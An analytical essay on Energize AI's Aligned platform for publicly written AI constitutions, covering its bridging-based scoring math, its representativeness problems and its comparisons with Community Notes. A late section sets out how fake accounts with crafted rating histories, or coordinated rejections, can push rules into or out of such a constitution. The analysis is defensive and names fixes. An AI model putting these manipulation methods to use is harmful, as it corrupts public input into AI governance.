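# Ethan Shaotran's case for letting the public write AI behavior rules

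## Why Shaotran wanted the public to write AI rules

In 2023 Ethan Shaotran, then a computer science student at Harvard, and his startup Energize AI built a website called Aligned. Members of the public use it to propose and rate guidelines, which are short written rules for how AI models should behave. The site's software combines the guidelines that win enough support into a constitution, a written set of principles or rules for an AI model to follow. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded the work with a $100,000 grant.

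In *Aligned*, Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) presented the site as a means of "global governance" for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, and eventually for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The software reflected their view that AI companies should not set the rules for their models alone and out of public sight. In their first tests, 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines.

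### Why a model needs written rules

Developers first train a language model to predict text, but this does not teach it which of the many possible responses it should give. They then train it further to behave as they want. This further training is part of alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute's announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight.

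A user, the company that runs the model and a person the user asks about may all want different things, so it is unclear whose intent the model should follow. The law settles some of these conflicts but leaves many open. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced the grant program that funded Aligned, gives examples such as when an assistant should criticize a public figure, whether it may give medical or legal advice, and how varied the people should be in pictures of "a CEO" from an image generator. If a developer writes no rules for these cases, the answers will be whatever its training data and paid raters happened to favor.

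Anthropic trains its Claude models directly on a written document, called a constitution, using a method called Constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft in light of a principle from the constitution and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those picks supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. Changing the constitution can therefore change how the model behaves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a study that fed public input into this method, calls it a promising starting point because the desired behavior is written in ordinary language, which people outside the company can read and argue about.

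OpenAI has its own text-based method, deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the steps. The company writes a specification of values and behaviors, collects requests from moral gray areas, and has a reasoning model reason carefully about whether each request fits the specification. Another model selects the best of that reasoning, which becomes training material. Such documents therefore matter a good deal, and McMullan and Frazier (2026) call them alignment's "highest-leverage point" in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*

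### The grant program

OpenAI's nonprofit arm announced Democratic Inputs to AI on May 25, 2023. It offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and then decide in a transparent way. Each team had to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants, publish a report by October 20 and release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI cared more about improving the processes than about the particular answers they produced, and it said the experiments were not binding, "at least for now".

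The grant program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance picked the ten winners. OpenAI (2023) lists Shaotran, Ido Pesok and Sam Jones as the Energize AI team in the program's code repository. Emi Liu joined them as an author of the paper.

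Aligned fits OpenAI's call closely, so it is hard to tell Shaotran's own convictions from the funder's wishes. OpenAI had named among its inspirations Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that shows a user-written note when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Energize AI (2023) based its rating method on that system. OpenAI had also asked for processes that scale and run online, and had written of overseeing "AGI and, ultimately, superintelligence". All three ideas appear in Shaotran's project.

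In September 2023 the teams showed their prototypes to one another, to OpenAI staff and to outside researchers. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), a set of notes by someone who attended, lists simplicity, scalability and transparency as the design principles for Aligned. The notes also describe the alternative, a shared Google document, as "too messy". On Aligned a participant proposes a guideline, an AI model tidies the wording and steers it away from partisan language, and other participants rate it. Rating a short text takes seconds, and software can add up any number of ratings without a moderator having to read through a discussion. However, people who only rate guidelines do not have to hear one another's reasons, and hearing reasons was part of what OpenAI had meant by deliberation.

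### The argument, claim by claim

Shaotran and colleagues begin by complaining that when the major AI labs have tried to gather input for alignment, they have often done so "behind closed doors". This was only partly true in 2023. That year the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on a pilot in which members of the US public ranked the AI risks that worried them most, and CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* links to the published report. OpenAI's grant program, which paid for Aligned, was also fairly public.

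The complaint applies more strongly to the next step, when a company decides what to do with the input. OpenAI kept that decision for itself in the terms of the grants. It did so again in its later collective alignment work, when it adopted some changes prompted by the public's answers and set others aside after internal review. Aligned produces a constitution in public, but it also leaves this decision to the lab, which is free to ignore the constitution.

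Shaotran and colleagues also want "a more trustworthy, public-facing approach to safety", and they report that the platform gave its community confidence and enjoyment. That is evidence only about people who took part. It doesn't show whether someone who has never heard of the site would trust a chatbot more because of it, which is what matters if the rules are to cover millions of users.

They call their approach "a constitutional committee framework", a phrase that echoes the founding of the United States. In a passage that The Daily Dot quoted in *He's working on Elon Musk's 'plutocratic coup'*, they write that in 1776 the country convened "a constitution committee" to draft a document to guide the nation. On Aligned, the committee is in effect everyone who takes part. Any participant can propose a guideline, and the participants' ratings determine what goes into the constitution.

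The comparison with the US Constitution is historically shaky. A convention wrote the Constitution in secret in 1787, and the text gained its authority afterwards, when elected conventions in the states debated and ratified it. If the precedent supports anything, it supports a public vote on a finished draft rather than drafting by the public.

Shaotran and colleagues also invite other labs to "plug and play" into Aligned, so that one platform could serve them all. People could then state their views once instead of separately to each company. But the invitation leaves out most of what labs need to adopt a process. Aviv Ovadya, who advised the grant program and works on democratic processes for companies, discussed those needs at the demonstration in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023). He argued that labs need a standard description of each process: what goes in and comes out, what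 side effects it has, how to evaluate it, and where it fits among the decisions that the company already makes.

A shared platform might also obscure real differences. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes "sovereign" models with constitutions of their own, would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined to keep a record of lasting disagreement. Aligned's constitution contains only the guidelines that passed, so it doesn't show readers where people disagreed.

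Shaotran and colleagues' most ambitious claim is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI that could handle most of the intellectual work people do. In another passage quoted by The Daily Dot, they write that AGI, by its general nature, "must be aligned with the values, interests, and intents of the general populace". They seem to reason that a system able to do nearly anything would affect nearly everyone, whereas a narrow tool mainly affects its users, and that everyone affected should have a say in how the system behaves.

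This premise is reasonable, but it sets a standard for the rules without settling who should write them. Engineers write building codes, and the codes can still serve the people who live in the buildings. The case for public authorship requires a further premise, either that no small group knows the public's values well enough to write on its behalf, or that people have a right to decide such things whatever the experts know. That premise still has to be defended, though it is easier to defend for chatbots than for building codes because chatbots, unlike I-beams, raise contested questions of value.

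A constitution helps only if the AI system follows it, and a better process for writing the rules would not ensure that a superintelligence follows them. AISI warns that alignment methods that work for today's models may not work for more capable ones.

### Openness, legitimacy and good rules

Much of the appeal of Shaotran's case comes from not distinguishing whether a process is open, whether its results have authority over people, and whether the resulting rules are good. A process can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

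Someone who never visited Aligned could find a chatbot following its constitution. The notes in *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* record this worry as a question about how the team would answer a person who protests, "I did not vote for these principles!" The entry below it, which names no speaker, reads "fully open / open source". That reply does not address the protest, because open code lets the objector check how a rule got into the constitution but gives them no reason to accept it.

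*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) traces a true constitution's authority to the "creative potential" of a self-governing people, and a few hundred participants on a website fall far short of that standard. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) sets a less demanding test, defining milestones by which an organization can make its decisions on AI more democratic, so that legitimacy can grow gradually. Aligned looks much better as an early step in that process than as a constitutional convention.

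Legitimate processes can also produce poor rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution involved a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everybody. Energize AI's rating method partly addresses this by favoring guidelines with support from people who otherwise disagree. But the easiest way to win support from opposing groups is to propose something so general that neither objects, and such a rule gives a model little guidance in a hard case.

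There is also some evidence that judging rules one at a time misses what people care about. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants compared two sets of constitutions that researchers had generated by different methods. They had little preference between the individual principles from each set, but when they saw whole constitutions side by side, they preferred one method's on every dimension the researchers measured, so the mix of principles evidently mattered. Aligned collects ratings one guideline at a time, so people could like the individual guidelines but dislike the constitution as a whole.

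### The case for rules written by developers

If the aim is good rules, perhaps the people who build the models should write them. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, calls the constitutions that leading labs have written "very effective" and says Anthropic's recent models are arguably the most aligned the company has released. A developer can also watch a model misread a rule, reword it and test it again, which members of the public can't do from a rating page.

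Members of the public may also know too little about the subject. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, researchers recruited 1,002 people as a representative sample of the United States, but they kept a filter for familiarity with AI because a pilot without it had produced poor data, even after other attempts to educate participants. OpenAI noted in its call that questions about technology and children might need educators and psychologists.

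Engineers know better than anyone what a model will do with a given sentence, but that competence gives them no special standing to decide whether the model should criticize a politician. Frazier seems to recognize this, because the same essay that praises the labs' constitutions also proposes a People's AI Constitution Council.

A second argument for having developers write the rules is consistency. A drafting team can decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority, while a crowd may approve both. This argument is weaker than it appears, because public processes have editors too. *Collective Constitutional AI* stresses how many subjective decisions its organizers had to make between choosing a sample and training a model. A public process at least gives outsiders a chance to see the editing.

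The strongest objection seems to be about accountability. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the injured person can sue the company that runs it, and a regulator can demand an explanation. Nobody can sue several hundred people who clicked on a guideline, or make them explain it. Worse, a company that adopted the guideline could blame them when it went wrong. Any workable version of Shaotran's proposal would have to keep the company accountable for rules it did not write.

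Corporate accountability is also imperfect, because it tends to come after the harm and because companies answer to investors as well as courts. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, Perrigo asks what happens when "the incentives of capital conflict with the will of the people". Nonbinding public input cannot resolve that conflict. If companies stopped writing the rules, government officials could take over instead of the public. McMullan and Frazier describe an expansive effort by the US federal government to dictate the values of AI models through executive orders, procurement rules and other means.

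In the abstract of their paper, Shaotran and colleagues do not respond to concerns about consistency or liability. Their implicit reply on competence is to trust the ratings. The code that Energize AI released for compiling the constitution selects guidelines by their ratings alone, with no expert review. Another team in the program, by contrast, combined AI tools with expert editing or a final public vote, and OpenAI reported that the public still saw the process as trustworthy and legitimate.

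David Gerard, a writer critical of the AI industry, told The Daily Dot that the paper showed no understanding of "the hard bits of human governance". Gerard also thinks alignment is "an imaginary field", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that companies train their models on written rules every day. The remark about governance is fairer, because collecting popular rules is easier than deciding who amends them, who settles disputes over their meaning and who is responsible for the damage when one fails.

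### After Aligned

Energize AI soon turned to other work. By September 2024 Shaotran was working alone on Spark, an AI scheduling assistant, as he explained in Business Insider's *I'm a Harvard senior who balances college and my OpenAI-backed startup* (2024). The article credits Spark with the OpenAI grant, but the grant had funded Aligned. The Daily Dot reported that Wired had named him in early 2025 among the engineers working with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency.

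## How Aligned turned ratings into a constitution

An AI model reworded a participant's guideline, and other participants rated it. Aligned's software then scored the guideline from those ratings, and it either entered the public constitution or was left out. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* describes a constitution that both people and machines could read.

Rewording makes sense because people might dismiss a good rule written in angry language. In *Birdwatch*, which presents the Community Notes algorithm under the system's original name, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) point out that readers may take a combative tone as a cue to disregard a note's information. But rewording can also change a rule. Suppose someone proposes that chatbots stop "pushing woke ideas on kids". A neutral version might ask chatbots to give children balanced, age-appropriate information. More people would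 approve of that version, but it is a different rule. One question in the demonstration notes was whether the results would be substantially different with another AI model, and it applies particularly to the rewording step.

Energize AI (2023) released the scoring software as a notebook, a file that combines code with comments and saved output, for OpenAI's public repository of grant projects. The header is dated October 13, 2023, a week before the teams' reports were due, and the saved run is from September 25. The settings described here are the notebook's defaults, and the team may have used different ones for the constitution in its paper.

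### Predicting who will approve

Aligned used bridging, which ranks proposals by their support across opposed groups rather than by total votes. Counting approvals would be the simplest method, but a large group could then outvote a small one every time. OpenAI reported that another grant team, Collective Dialogues, ran into this problem. Each of its sessions included a few people who felt strongly that restricting AI assistants from answering certain questions was wrong, and majority voting produced outcomes they strongly disagreed with.

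To do this, the software has to work out who is opposed to whom. It does so from the ratings alone, without asking about anyone's politics. For each user and guideline, it predicts approval with a formula from Community Notes:

predicted approval = μ + user intercept + guideline intercept + (user position × guideline position)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and any other rating as 0. The first term, μ, is the same for every rating and measures how readily people approve guidelines in general. The user intercept measures how readily one person approves them, so it is high for someone who approves nearly everything.

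The positions are numbers on a single scale of viewpoint. If a user and a guideline are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and the predicted approval goes up. If they are on opposite sides, the predicted approval goes down. Nobody defines in advance what the scale means. The software places people who rate alike near one another, and the scale ends up representing whatever disagreement best explains the ratings.

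The guideline intercept is the part of a guideline's approval that the other terms don't explain. Aligned selects guidelines by this number because it is high only when people approve of a guideline more than their viewpoints and general generosity would predict.

The software finds all these values together by making many small adjustments to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one rating, the loss is

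(actual rating − predicted approval)² + 0.15 × (μ² + user intercept² + guideline intercept²) + 0.03 × (|user position| + |guideline position|)

and the software averages this over all ratings. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a position matters, not its sign. The first part of the loss penalizes bad predictions and the rest penalizes large values. A guideline intercept of 0.5 adds 0.0375 to the loss for each of the guideline's ratings, while a guideline position of 0.5 adds only 0.015. The model therefore tends to attribute approval to viewpoint where it can, and to credit the guideline itself only with what is left over.

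### Two guidelines with the same support

Suppose there are 50 raters, 40 at position +1 and 10 at −1, with μ set to 0.3 and every user intercept set to 0. The real software would adjust these values too, but holding them fixed keeps the calculation short.

In each camp, 80% of raters approve guideline A. Everyone in the larger camp approves guideline B, and everyone in the smaller camp rejects it. Raw support is the share of all raters who approve a guideline, and it is 80% (40 out of 50) for both.

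The loss for a guideline is smallest when its intercept and position satisfy two equations. For guideline A they are

1.15 × intercept + 0.6 × position = 0.5

0.6 × intercept + position = 0.285

The 0.5 is the average approval, 0.8, minus μ. The 0.6 is the raters' average position, and the 1.15 is 1 plus the penalty on intercepts. The 0.285 measures how closely approval tracks the raters' positions, after a small deduction for the penalty on positions. For guideline B, the first equation is the same, but the 0.285 becomes 0.605 because approval depends entirely on which camp a rater is in.

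Solving the equations gives guideline A an intercept of about 0.42 and a position of 0.04. Guideline B gets an intercept of about 0.17 and a position of 0.50, so the larger camp's viewpoint accounts for most of guideline B's approval in the model.

To enter the constitution, a guideline needs an intercept above 0.375, at least five ratings and raw support of at least 80%. Guideline A passes. Guideline B has the same number of approvals but fails because its intercept is too low.

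Bridging works less well when one camp is very small, because it needs a fair number of people on both sides to recognize agreement between them. Suppose 80% of each camp still approve guideline A. If the camps are equal in size, the guideline's intercept is 0.43. With a 90–10 split it falls to 0.38, which barely passes, and with a 95–5 split it falls to 0.32, which fails. The intercept falls because, when nearly everyone is at +1, a shared viewpoint explains the approval almost as well as the guideline's own merit does, and at a lower penalty. These figures are only indicative, since a full fit would also move the raters' positions.

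To pass the threshold, a guideline also has to do better than the others, as well as win broad support. If everyone approved every guideline, the best fit would split that approval equally among μ, the user intercepts and the guideline intercepts, at about 0.32 each. No guideline would pass 0.375, and the constitution would be empty. This is an extreme case, since real ratings vary.

For each guideline that passes, the software calculates a "consensus score" and sends it to the site:

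score = (1.1 − support) × intercept + support − 0.1

Guideline A would score about 0.83. Guideline B would have scored 0.75 if it had entered, so the two are much closer on this score than on their intercepts. Because the score is mostly raw support with a small bonus for bridging, comparing scores shows little about which guidelines united opposing camps.

### What changed from Community Notes

Community Notes originally used a simpler rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues replaced it with the formula above and tested the change in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Democrats found the new method's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about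 ten points. In a later survey, the new method's notes reduced agreement less, by about 26%.

This is good evidence that bridging can find text that people on both sides value. It is weaker evidence for Aligned, because a rule for an AI model usually can't be checked against the facts the way a note about a tweet can. The surveys could measure whether a note left readers better informed, but there is no similar test for whether a chatbot should criticize a politician.

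Energize AI kept the formula and the penalty weights of 0.15 and 0.03, but changed much of what surrounds them.

| | Community Notes in 2022 | Aligned's released code |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on positions | Based on their squares | Based on their absolute size |
| Intercept needed | At least 0.40 | Above 0.375 |
| Raw support needed | No minimum | At least 80% |
| Ratings needed per text | 5 | 5 |
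| Ratings needed per rater | 10 | No minimum |
| Check on raters' records | Yes, followed by a second fit | None |

The different penalty on positions matters little in the example. With squared positions, guideline A would get 0.41 and guideline B would still get 0.17. The 80% minimum matters more, because it brings back something close to the supermajority rule that Community Notes had dropped and requires a guideline on Aligned to be popular as well as bridging.

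The largest change from Community Notes is that the released code for Aligned counts every rater. Community Notes fits its model once, gives each note a provisional label, and removes raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. It also removes people who have written too many poor notes. Together these filters discard roughly half of the raters and ratings before the second fit.

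Counting all raters equally seems right for a process meant to be democratic. Although someone who often disagrees with the verdict on factual notes may be a poor judge of facts, a person who often disagrees about values may just belong to a minority, and removing them would make the consensus look stronger than it is. The drawback is that careless or hostile raters count as much as anyone else.

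### Five ratings can be enough

The five-rating minimum is low, and the loss doesn't compensate by shrinking the intercepts of guidelines with few ratings more than others. The software applies the penalties once per rating, so a guideline with ten times as many ratings also has ten times the total penalty, and the number of ratings cancels out. If a guideline's position is 0 and its raters have user intercepts of 0, its intercept is its average unexplained approval divided by 1.15, however few people rated it.

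With μ at 0.3, four approvals out of five leave 0.5 unexplained, so the guideline's intercept is 0.5 / 1.15, or 0.43, and it enters the constitution. Forty approvals out of fifty give the same intercept, though they are far better evidence of broad support. If only 60% of the public would approve a guideline, five random raters would still give it at least four approvals about a third of the time, while fifty would give it at least forty less than 1% of the time.

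A fixed penalty for each guideline would help. If the penalty equaled the current total for fifty ratings, the guideline with fifty raters would stay at 0.43, but the one with five would drop to 0.20 and need more ratings. Energize AI may have copied the problem from *Birdwatch*, whose formula also places the penalties inside the sum over ratings.

The released code has another problem with guidelines that have few ratings. The software gives each new guideline a random intercept between 0 and 1, then adjusts it in steps that are smaller for guidelines with fewer ratings. It takes at least 100 steps and stops once the loss has almost stopped changing. The saved run stopped at exactly 100. If the site had 10,000 ratings in total, 100 steps would move the intercept of a guideline with five ratings only about 1% of the way from its random start to its best value. Later runs continue from the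 stored values, so the error would shrink over time, but until then the random start could decide whether the guideline passed the intercept test.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, observe that the Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and they propose a method that needs fewer ratings. Aligned could not adopt this kind of fix as easily, because giving some raters more influence is easier to defend for checking facts than for deciding how an AI model should behave.

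### One scale for every disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues used a single scale of viewpoint for practical reasons. They had about 124,000 ratings from 3,261 raters, and adding a second scale reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more scales as the number of contributors grew. Energize AI's code also uses one scale by default but allows more.

One scale may capture most of the disagreement on a social network full of political argument. But rules for AI models cover medical advice, religion, privacy, children and many other topics, and people who agree about one may disagree about another. A parent might want strict limits on what chatbots tell children but very few on medical advice.

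Suppose 90% of raters approve a guideline on religious questions, and the other 10%, all members of one faith, reject it. If the scale happens to separate that group from everyone else, with the group at −1 and the others at +1, the guideline's intercept is about 0.16 and it fails. If the scale instead reflects attitudes to technology, with half of all raters on each side and the religious group split evenly between them, the same votes give an intercept of 0.52. The guideline then passes easily, because the group's unanimous objection has the same effect as scattered complaints from 10% of raters.

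The person who took the demonstration notes asked whether Aligned adjusted for minority or culturally disadvantaged groups or was "just simple by numbers". The released code makes no such adjustment. An optional step at the end of the notebook uploads demographic data about the paid participants, but only after the software has chosen and published the constitution. Energize AI could have used that data to check whether any group had rejected a guideline that passed, provided enough members of the group had rated it.

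### Rules judged one at a time

The selection code does not compare the texts of the guidelines, so two guidelines that are nearly the same or that conflict could both enter the constitution. If the same people rated both and each had 80% support, at least 60% of them must have approved both, which is unlikely if the two flatly contradict each other. But participants do not all rate the same guidelines, so different people could approve each one.

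Conflicts that appear only in certain cases are more likely. Most people would probably approve both a rule that a chatbot should keep what users tell it private and a rule that it should alert someone when a user is in danger. Together, these rules don't settle what a chatbot should do when a user confides a plan to hurt someone. Aligned's ratings measure how much people like each rule, which is a poor guide to which should take priority.

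One alternative is to have people judge a whole constitution, as participants did in *Beyond Preferences*. They liked the constitution from the researchers' new method more than the one from Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method that infers principles from records of which of two AI answers people preferred. The new method also uses the reasons people gave for those choices and their general statements about how AI should behave.

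General statements matter because some concerns rarely come up in ordinary use. A person comparing two polite answers has little reason to mention privacy or dangerous advice, so principles drawn only from such comparisons can leave them out. Participants judged the new method's constitution to be more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. Coherence and pluralism depend largely on how principles fit together, so rating one guideline at a time would mostly fail to measure them.

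The new method also groups similar principles and merges duplicates, and it groups the general statements in a way meant to keep different value groups represented. Aligned's released code does neither. However, a better constitution may have only a modest practical effect. Models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on standard benchmarks, although the one trained on the preferred constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

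In the released notebook, Aligned's software selects the guidelines and sends the list to the site without first having participants rate the assembled constitution.

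## What the test shows about representation, manipulation and scale

Energize AI tested Aligned with 680 people, who produced a constitution of 30 guidelines. In the abstract of their paper, Shaotran and colleagues report that it had "93% overall support". They do not state there who the participants were, how many guidelines the participants proposed in all, how many ratings each guideline received, or how the team measured the community's "confidence and enjoyment". They also give no examples of the guidelines, and Energize AI released its code without the participants' data.

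Without the missing number of proposals, readers can't judge how much the participants agreed. They agreed on most of the guidelines if they proposed 40, but if they proposed 1,000, the constitution contains only the least controversial 3%.

### What 93% support means

The 93% is probably the average share of raters who approved each guideline in the constitution. Under the released code's default settings, a guideline needed at least 80% approval to be included, so the average could not have been below 80%.

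Luck also inflates an average like this, because guidelines with few ratings can pass by chance. If 70% of the public would approve each proposed guideline, and each got only five ratings, those that reached 80% would average 86% support. If 90% of the public would approve each one, those that passed would average 93%. The effect shrinks as ratings accumulate, and even allowing for it, participants probably liked most of the guidelines that got in.

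Participants could support most of the guidelines without endorsing the whole constitution. Suppose all 680 people had rated all 30 guidelines, and each guideline had exactly 93% support. The average participant would then have rejected about two. The share approving all 30 could be anywhere from 93%, if the same people objected every time, to zero, if everyone objected to at least one. If objections were independent, it would be about 11%.

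People can accept a constitution while disliking parts of it, so the way to find out whether they accept it is to ask them about the whole document. *Beyond Preferences* treats the constitutions its method produces as candidates that developers should check with the people concerned before training a model on them. Its participants gave the most weight to factuality when they chose between whole constitutions, although they had rated principles about factuality much like any others. Energize AI could have asked a new group of people to rate its finished constitution. That would also have removed the effect of luck, because the new group's ratings would have played no part in choosing the guidelines.

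High support is also weak evidence about disputed cases. The Collective Dialogues team broke its results down by party, and OpenAI reported that all the guidelines from its US participants, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support across Democrats, Independents and Republicans. But according to OpenAI's transcript of the demonstration day, the team's presenter wondered whether it had picked an issue that "just wasn't that contentious". The same doubt applies to Aligned's 93%, which comes with no breakdown.

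### Who took part and who was missing

Energize AI's code fetches demographic data on its paid participants from Prolific, a site for paid surveys, so they were probably recruited there. Energize AI seems to have welcomed volunteers too. In the demonstration transcript, an unnamed presenter, apparently from Energize AI, invites anyone interested to join and describes an ongoing effort to reach communities with different backgrounds, ideologies, cultures and income levels.

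The grant program's published lessons suggest how such recruitment can go wrong. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimistic people were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave in general. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to digital technology, and the tools often worked less well for those they did reach. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and other Filipino languages with existing speech recognition software.

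Aligned's formula partly corrects for enthusiasm, because μ and the user intercepts account for a general readiness to approve, but it can't correct for the absence of people who never take part. If people who distrust AI never sign up, the viewpoint scale won't represent them. A guideline could then appear to unite opposed camps even though the most opposed people had never seen it.

Community Notes has a version of this problem despite its size. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the site's smallest language communities lose notes because they have too few raters to establish agreement across viewpoints. It also reports a second axis of disagreement that is largely independent of left and right and that a model with one scale misses. The paper provisionally interprets this axis as trust in institutions. It might matter even more for AI rules, since people with the same politics could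 disagree about whether a chatbot should defer to official health advice.

Bridging can also drop the rules that matter most to a minority. Any rating other than "helpful" counts as 0, so being indifferent to a rule counts against it as much as strongly opposing it. Suppose 5% of raters are blind and badly want chatbots to describe images in detail, while half of the other raters see no need for such a rule. Support would be about 53%, and the guideline would fail even if nobody opposed it.

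Two other grant teams worked on this. Inclusive.AI let people spread voting tokens across statements to show how strongly they felt about each. It also tested quadratic voting, in which a person's votes equal the square root of the tokens they spend, so four tokens give two votes. Participants considered methods fairer and more democratic when they recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

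Generative Social Choice guaranteed places to groups in proportion to their size. With 30 places and 680 people, any group of about 23 who could all agree on a statement was guaranteed that at least one member would be represented by a statement that member liked. On Aligned, those 23 would have to persuade roughly 80% of raters. But proportional places suit a summary of opinion better than a set of rules, because statements from different groups may contradict one another and a model still has to act.

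Defenders of public rule-writing can reasonably reply that organizers can reduce skewed recruitment by choosing the participants. They can set quotas for age, income or politics, or draw people at random from the population. Neither method fully solves the problem, since people can decline the invitation, and even the representative US sample for *Collective Constitutional AI* excluded people unfamiliar with AI. A reasonable compromise for Aligned would be to let anyone propose a guideline and have a random sample decide on it. This would preserve the open participation that Shaotran wanted.

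Random selection does not help the blind users, who would still be 5% of the sample. Recording disagreement is a better reply in their case. *Living constitutions* proposes that a contested provision carry one or more minority versions with the same standing as the main text. To qualify, a disagreement would have to persist after informed discussion, concern values more than facts, and be shared by a group rather than scattered individuals. If the same group kept ending up in the minority, anyone could see the pattern and ask whether others had captured the process.

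The constitution would then be less clear about how a model should handle a contested provision. The model could describe the range of views, follow the main version by default or hand the decision to a human. The constitution would leave that choice to whoever trains and deploys the model, which would suit a company that wants to keep control.

Many grant teams also found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. OpenAI's answer was to look for deeper values that change slowly, and to repeat the process often enough to notice real shifts. Participants in the Collective Dialogues sessions seemed to agree, since a clause calling for regular updates to the chosen policy averaged 85% support.

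### Faking agreement

Nobody had much reason to attack the 2023 test, because OpenAI had announced that the experiments were not binding. A constitution that controlled a popular chatbot would be a much more attractive target. The best evidence of what attackers could do comes from Community Notes, whose formula Aligned adapted.

In the simplest attack, one person opens many accounts and approves the same proposal with all of them. Bridging resists this quite well. Guideline B from the earlier example had 40 approvals at +1 and 10 rejections at −1. Under the same simplified settings, no number of extra approvals from accounts at +1 would raise its intercept above 0.17.

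However, nine fake accounts at −1 would be enough to get the guideline into the constitution. If they all approved it, its intercept would rise to 0.38 and its raw support to 83%. The attacker only has to get the software to classify the nine accounts as belonging to the other side.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can make fake accounts appear to hold different viewpoints. The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, so an attacker can give each account a false history. The researchers trained a small model to predict from a note's text how the algorithm would score it, then had each fake account rate notes as a person with the desired viewpoint would. In a simulation with real data from X, 100 fake accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up spread across most of the viewpoint scale.

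Once the accounts are in place, they all approve the target note. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality scores needed fewer than ten of these approvals to pass the threshold. None of the notes that the algorithm had scored as clearly unhelpful could pass with so few. The researchers estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts.

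They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. Aligned's formula has the same flaw. Suppose ten raters at +0.5 approve a guideline and nobody else rates it. Its intercept is 0.20, because the model attributes most of the approval to the raters' shared viewpoint. If a rater at +1 then rejects the guideline, a shared viewpoint no longer explains the approvals, so the model attributes more of the approval to the guideline itself. The intercept rises to 0.53 and the guideline passes, although nobody from the other side has rated it.

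These results concern the core formula. X has added other defenses, including software that looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and a requirement for several "helpful" ratings from each side. Aligned's released selection code contains none of these defenses. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI and so have an interest in its reputation, but they published the weakness along with a fix.

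X's defense against fake accounts seems better than identity checks, which make fake accounts harder to create but also keep out real people, often the same people who are already hard to recruit. X recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If raters had a 1% chance of being asked about a particular note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Aligned could get similar protection by assigning guidelines to raters at random, which is another argument for the compromise above.

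### Blocking rules and flooding the process

Attackers can also keep good proposals out. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters worked together to reject helpful notes from one side, the algorithm published none of those notes, while notes from the other side were unaffected. In more polarized populations, as few as 5% could block nearly all their targets. The filter that removes unreliable raters stopped working once enough bad raters shifted the consensus it relied on.

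Blocking a guideline on Aligned doesn't take such sophistication, because each guideline needs at least 80% approval. If 93% of honest raters approve a guideline, hostile raters need to make up only about 14% of the total to pull it below 80%. The software can't distinguish them from a sincere minority of the same size. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in real data. Some notes lost their status after X displayed them, partly because a small group of dissimilar raters judged them harshly. Those raters could be partisans trying to suppress a correction or people with a fair objection who had only just seen the note.

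AI makes it easy to write proposals as well. X opened Community Notes to automated writers in July 2025, and Indicator, a news outlet, found that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. This isn't necessarily bad, since the AI writer tested in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) had a larger share of its notes rated helpful than 84.7% of human writers did. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), most of the successful AI notes appeared on posts for which no human had proposed one, and human raters still decide which notes X shows.

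Aligned, though, is partly meant to let the public write the rules. If AI systems wrote half of the guidelines and people only approved them, the public could veto the rules but would no longer be writing them. A large number of proposals would also use up the raters' time. Fortune (2025) reported on a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes in English, only 3.1% of which went live.

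### A simulated constitution under attack

*Living constitutions* offers more encouraging evidence from a simulation in which 1,000 citizens propose rules and dispute existing ones, and a committee of 50 decides. The process withstood bad intentions among half the citizens, assuming 75% of the committee meant well.

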